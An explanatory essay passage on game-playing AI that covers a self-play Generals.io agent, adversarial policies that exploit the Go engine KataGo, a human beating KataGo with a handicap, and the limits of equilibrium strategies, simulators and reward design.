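A group in Prague tested part of the approach on Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Armies grow with the territory a player holds, and capturing the enemy general wins the game. Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army. Both sides move at the same time, every half second.

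*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) describes the group's first program, which used three common aids. The program began by imitating 16,320 games between people, which took it to about 150th on the public ranking. Ordinary self-play then took it into the top 100, where it settled into a very aggressive style that good defenders could beat. It reached the top 25 after the group added extra rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and trained it against a small pool of its earlier versions.

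The second program dropped all three aids. It started from random play, was rewarded based only on whether it won or lost, and always trained against its current self, using PPO with a bonus for randomness. After a week of training on four GPUs, it reached first place in a ranking of over 5,000 players. Straka and colleagues report that over two months it came first in all ten weekly tables and won 946 of 1,147 rated games.

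By 20 September 2026, the program had 221 wins and 85 losses against the two highest-ranked people (189–67 against one and 32–18 against the other), up from 199 wins and 70 losses at an earlier count. Both knew they were playing a program. The half-second turns probably helped it, since a person has to read the whole board and enter a move in that time. Straka adds that other people have since built on the published code, and that the program had slipped to second place.

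The program had some human help in learning. A program that moves at random almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size map, so the researchers began training with the two generals two to six cells apart and increased the distance as the program improved. They also chose by hand what it should remember about earlier turns.

The case against extra rewards is weaker than Straka's account implies. Straka reports that the program learned more slowly with them and later became unstable. But in the more careful experiment that Straka and colleagues published, programs with extra rewards were 150 Elo points ahead after 24 hours and still 90 ahead after 48. The shrinking gap fits the idea that a program can do without extra rewards if it plays enough games, but they did help at first.

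The Generals.io program has no belief network and no search, so its success is evidence only for the self-play half of the Ataraxos method. Self-play worked there even though Generals.io, with its simultaneous moves and growing armies, has little in common with Stratego beyond hidden information.

### Strong programs can have serious weaknesses

Beating people does not show how much a program could lose to the best possible opponent. The clearest warning comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had also learned through self-play and was already far better than any human.

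The researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against it. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the numbers inside the network. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough.

The first adversary exploited the rule that a game of Go ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy by forbidding KataGo to pass too early, and trained a new adversary.

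The second adversary led KataGo to form a ring with a large group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and more than 97% against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the adversary won 72% of games.

These win rates give a lower limit on exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who wins 97% of games averages 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94. Equilibrium play would average at least zero over equal numbers of games with each colour, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.94 out of a maximum of 1. At ten million positions per move, it is at least 0.44.

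The adversary loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Self-play did not expose the weakness, probably because KataGo does not play so strangely against itself. Human experts who learned the ring trick could use it to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions like those in the attack. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), after a year of repairs a new adversary still beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a different attack, which led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones. This attack worked less well against deeper search than the ring attacks had.

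In July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented this as a first for humans, but the terms favored Shin. He began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

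A second Chinese report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), gives Shin a 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. It also cites a Korean newspaper that considered the result remarkable because KataGo had been beating professionals overwhelmingly even when they had two extra stones. Shin won the last two games by 4½ and 11½ points, mainly by avoiding fights and protecting his lead.

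The series therefore measures KataGo's advantage over the best human in normal play, which is something like two stones. It revealed no new weakness in KataGo. Even a player who loses badly to amateurs can beat KataGo in an even game by using the right trick, but the world's best player needs a large head start to win by normal play.

It is not known whether Ataraxos has a similar weakness. Its training was designed more deliberately than KataGo's to approach equilibrium, and it randomizes its setups and moves, which makes it harder to steer into a prepared trap. An attacker also can't see its pieces. But an attacker could exploit the hidden information too, by learning to mislead the belief network.

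Somebody could test fairly cheaply how exploitable Ataraxos is. Sokota and colleagues give no figure, but they have released their code. The attack on KataGo took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and 14% of the $8,000 that Ataraxos cost is about $1,100. An adversary for Stratego might need a larger share, since it would also have to learn to deal with hidden pieces.

### More players and shared interests

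Even a program that played an exact equilibrium would lose its guarantee in some games. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and if one differs from the other two, that player pays each of them $1. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses at random. Each player then pays $2 a quarter of the time, as the odd one out, and receives $1 half the time, for an average of zero.

Now suppose that two of the players agree in advance on a secret random list of heads and tails and both follow it. The third player then differs from the other two half the time and loses an average of $1 a game with any strategy, including the equilibrium one.

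In a game with more than two players, a program's opponents can gang up on it, which can't happen between two players with opposed interests. A program can still do well with more players, as Pluribus did when it beat professionals at six-player poker, but it has to rely on its opponents not working together.

Dou dizhu has three players but avoids most of this problem because the rules fix the teams. The problem remains in the free-for-all version of Generals.io. A player who captures a general there gets all the loser's land and half the army, so two players who wear each other down can let a third win. Straka and colleagues built a simulator for that version and for team games, but trained their program only for two players.

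Shared interests cause a different problem, even with two players. In Hanabi, one team might use a hint to mean "play this card" while another uses the same hint to mean "keep this card". Either convention can work perfectly if everyone follows it, but players from different teams would misunderstand each other. A program that scores highly with copies of itself therefore may not play well with a stranger.

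The same thing can go wrong in a negotiation. Suppose a buyer and a seller can share $10. Each names an amount, and they both get what they asked for if the total is no more than $10. Otherwise they get nothing. If the seller asks for $7 and the buyer for $3, neither can gain by changing their request alone, because asking for more would leave them with nothing and asking for less would get them less. The same is true if both ask for $5.

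Self-play might settle on either outcome. If a seller program learned to ask for $7 and then met a person who considered an even split fair, their demands would total $12 and both would get nothing. A mismatch like this can't hurt an equilibrium player in a two-player zero-sum game.

Sokota and colleagues mention financial markets, military conflict and negotiations as real situations with hidden information. Markets have many participants, both sides in a negotiation can gain from a deal, and both sides in a war can lose, so the guarantee that makes equilibrium such a good target in Stratego doesn't apply to any of them.

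### The need for a fast and accurate simulator

Sokota and colleagues limit their claim about practical uses to problems for which people can build "fast, accurate simulators". Ataraxos finished 163 million training games. Learning from the same number of hour-long real negotiations would take a program about 18,600 years, or nearly 19 years with a thousand running at once.

Generals.io shows how much simulator speed matters. The first program's simulator produced about 3,500 steps per second. At that rate, the 260 billion steps that Straka gives for the second program would have taken more than two years. The new simulator, which runs on a GPU, can produce over 40 million steps per second. Straka describes the human games and extra rewards as ways of coping with too little experience, and the faster simulator largely removed the need for them.

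Speed is useful only if the simulator behaves like the real thing. Straka and colleagues checked theirs by replaying 10,000 ranked games, and every cell matched the official version on every turn. Nobody can check a war simulator this way. Analysts could replay a past conflict, but the record shows only what happened, and a simulator must also predict what would have happened if either side had acted differently.

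Small differences from the real rules can be harmless, and the stricter draw rule in Ataraxos's training even helped. But its developers knew exactly what the difference was and could test its effect. Small details can also matter. The passing trick against KataGo depended on how the rules counted territory when the game ended.

Developers also need a way to tell the program who won. In Stratego, capturing the Flag wins the game. A security service that prevents an attack may never learn that anyone had planned one, and negotiators may disagree for years about whether a treaty succeeded. In such cases, developers would have to give the program a substitute measure, such as territory held or incidents reported.

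The first Generals.io program is a mild example of how extra rewards can change the way a program plays. Its extra rewards were mathematically guaranteed not to change which strategies were best, but Straka found that programs trained with different weights for land, armies and castles played visibly differently. One expanded more, another hoarded its army, and another concentrated on castles. The guarantee holds for a program that has finished learning, and these programs had not.

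The timing of the reward can change how a program plays. When the researchers made later results count for less, a losing program stalled to postpone its defeat instead of taking a chance on a comeback, and a winning one took unnecessary risks to finish sooner. They could correct this because they knew that only winning mattered. In a real conflict, people may also care about time, cost and casualties, and may disagree on how to weigh them.

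Some practical problems do suit these methods, such as auctions with fixed rules, a limited set of bids and a clear payoff. Researchers have tried several of the methods on a small takeover auction. Developers would still have to specify how much the prize is worth to each bidder, and if those values were wrong, the program would learn a strategy for a different auction from the one it had to bid in.

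### Bluffing without knowing the opponent

Ataraxos bluffs without any information about the person it is playing, because its search models every opponent as playing the way Ataraxos does.

We can calculate the resulting loss in the small bluffing game from earlier. Blue threatens with every strong piece and, at equilibrium, with half of the weak ones. The table compares Blue's average result with what a player could get by knowing how often this particular Red retreats.

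| How often Red retreats | Blue's average at equilibrium | Best bluffing rate against this Red | Blue's average at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.75 | Always | 1.00 |
| Nine times in ten | 0.75 | Always | 0.90 |
| Three times in four | 0.75 | Any | 0.75 |
| Half the time | 0.75 | Never | 1.00 |
| Never | 0.75 | Never | 1.50 |

The equilibrium bluffing strategy earns the same against a timid player as against a stubborn one. Against a player who never retreats, it earns only half of what the best counter-strategy would.

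Self-play can still teach a network a lot about hidden facts. Straka and colleagues found a part of their Generals.io network that seemed to track the enemy general before the program had seen it. They divided the map into 64 blocks and recorded which one this part of the network focused on. After the armies had met, but before either general was revealed to its enemy, that block contained the enemy general on 32% of turns, against 1.6% for a random guess, and was within one block of it on 79%. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove the program used the information to choose its moves.

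The network had learned where a general was likely to be, given how copies of the program play. A negotiator who pretends to have another buyer needs to know whether the other person will believe it, and how they will react if they find out it is false. That depends on the person's experience, reputation and pride, and on what the two have said to each other before, and games between copies of a program contain no evidence about these things.
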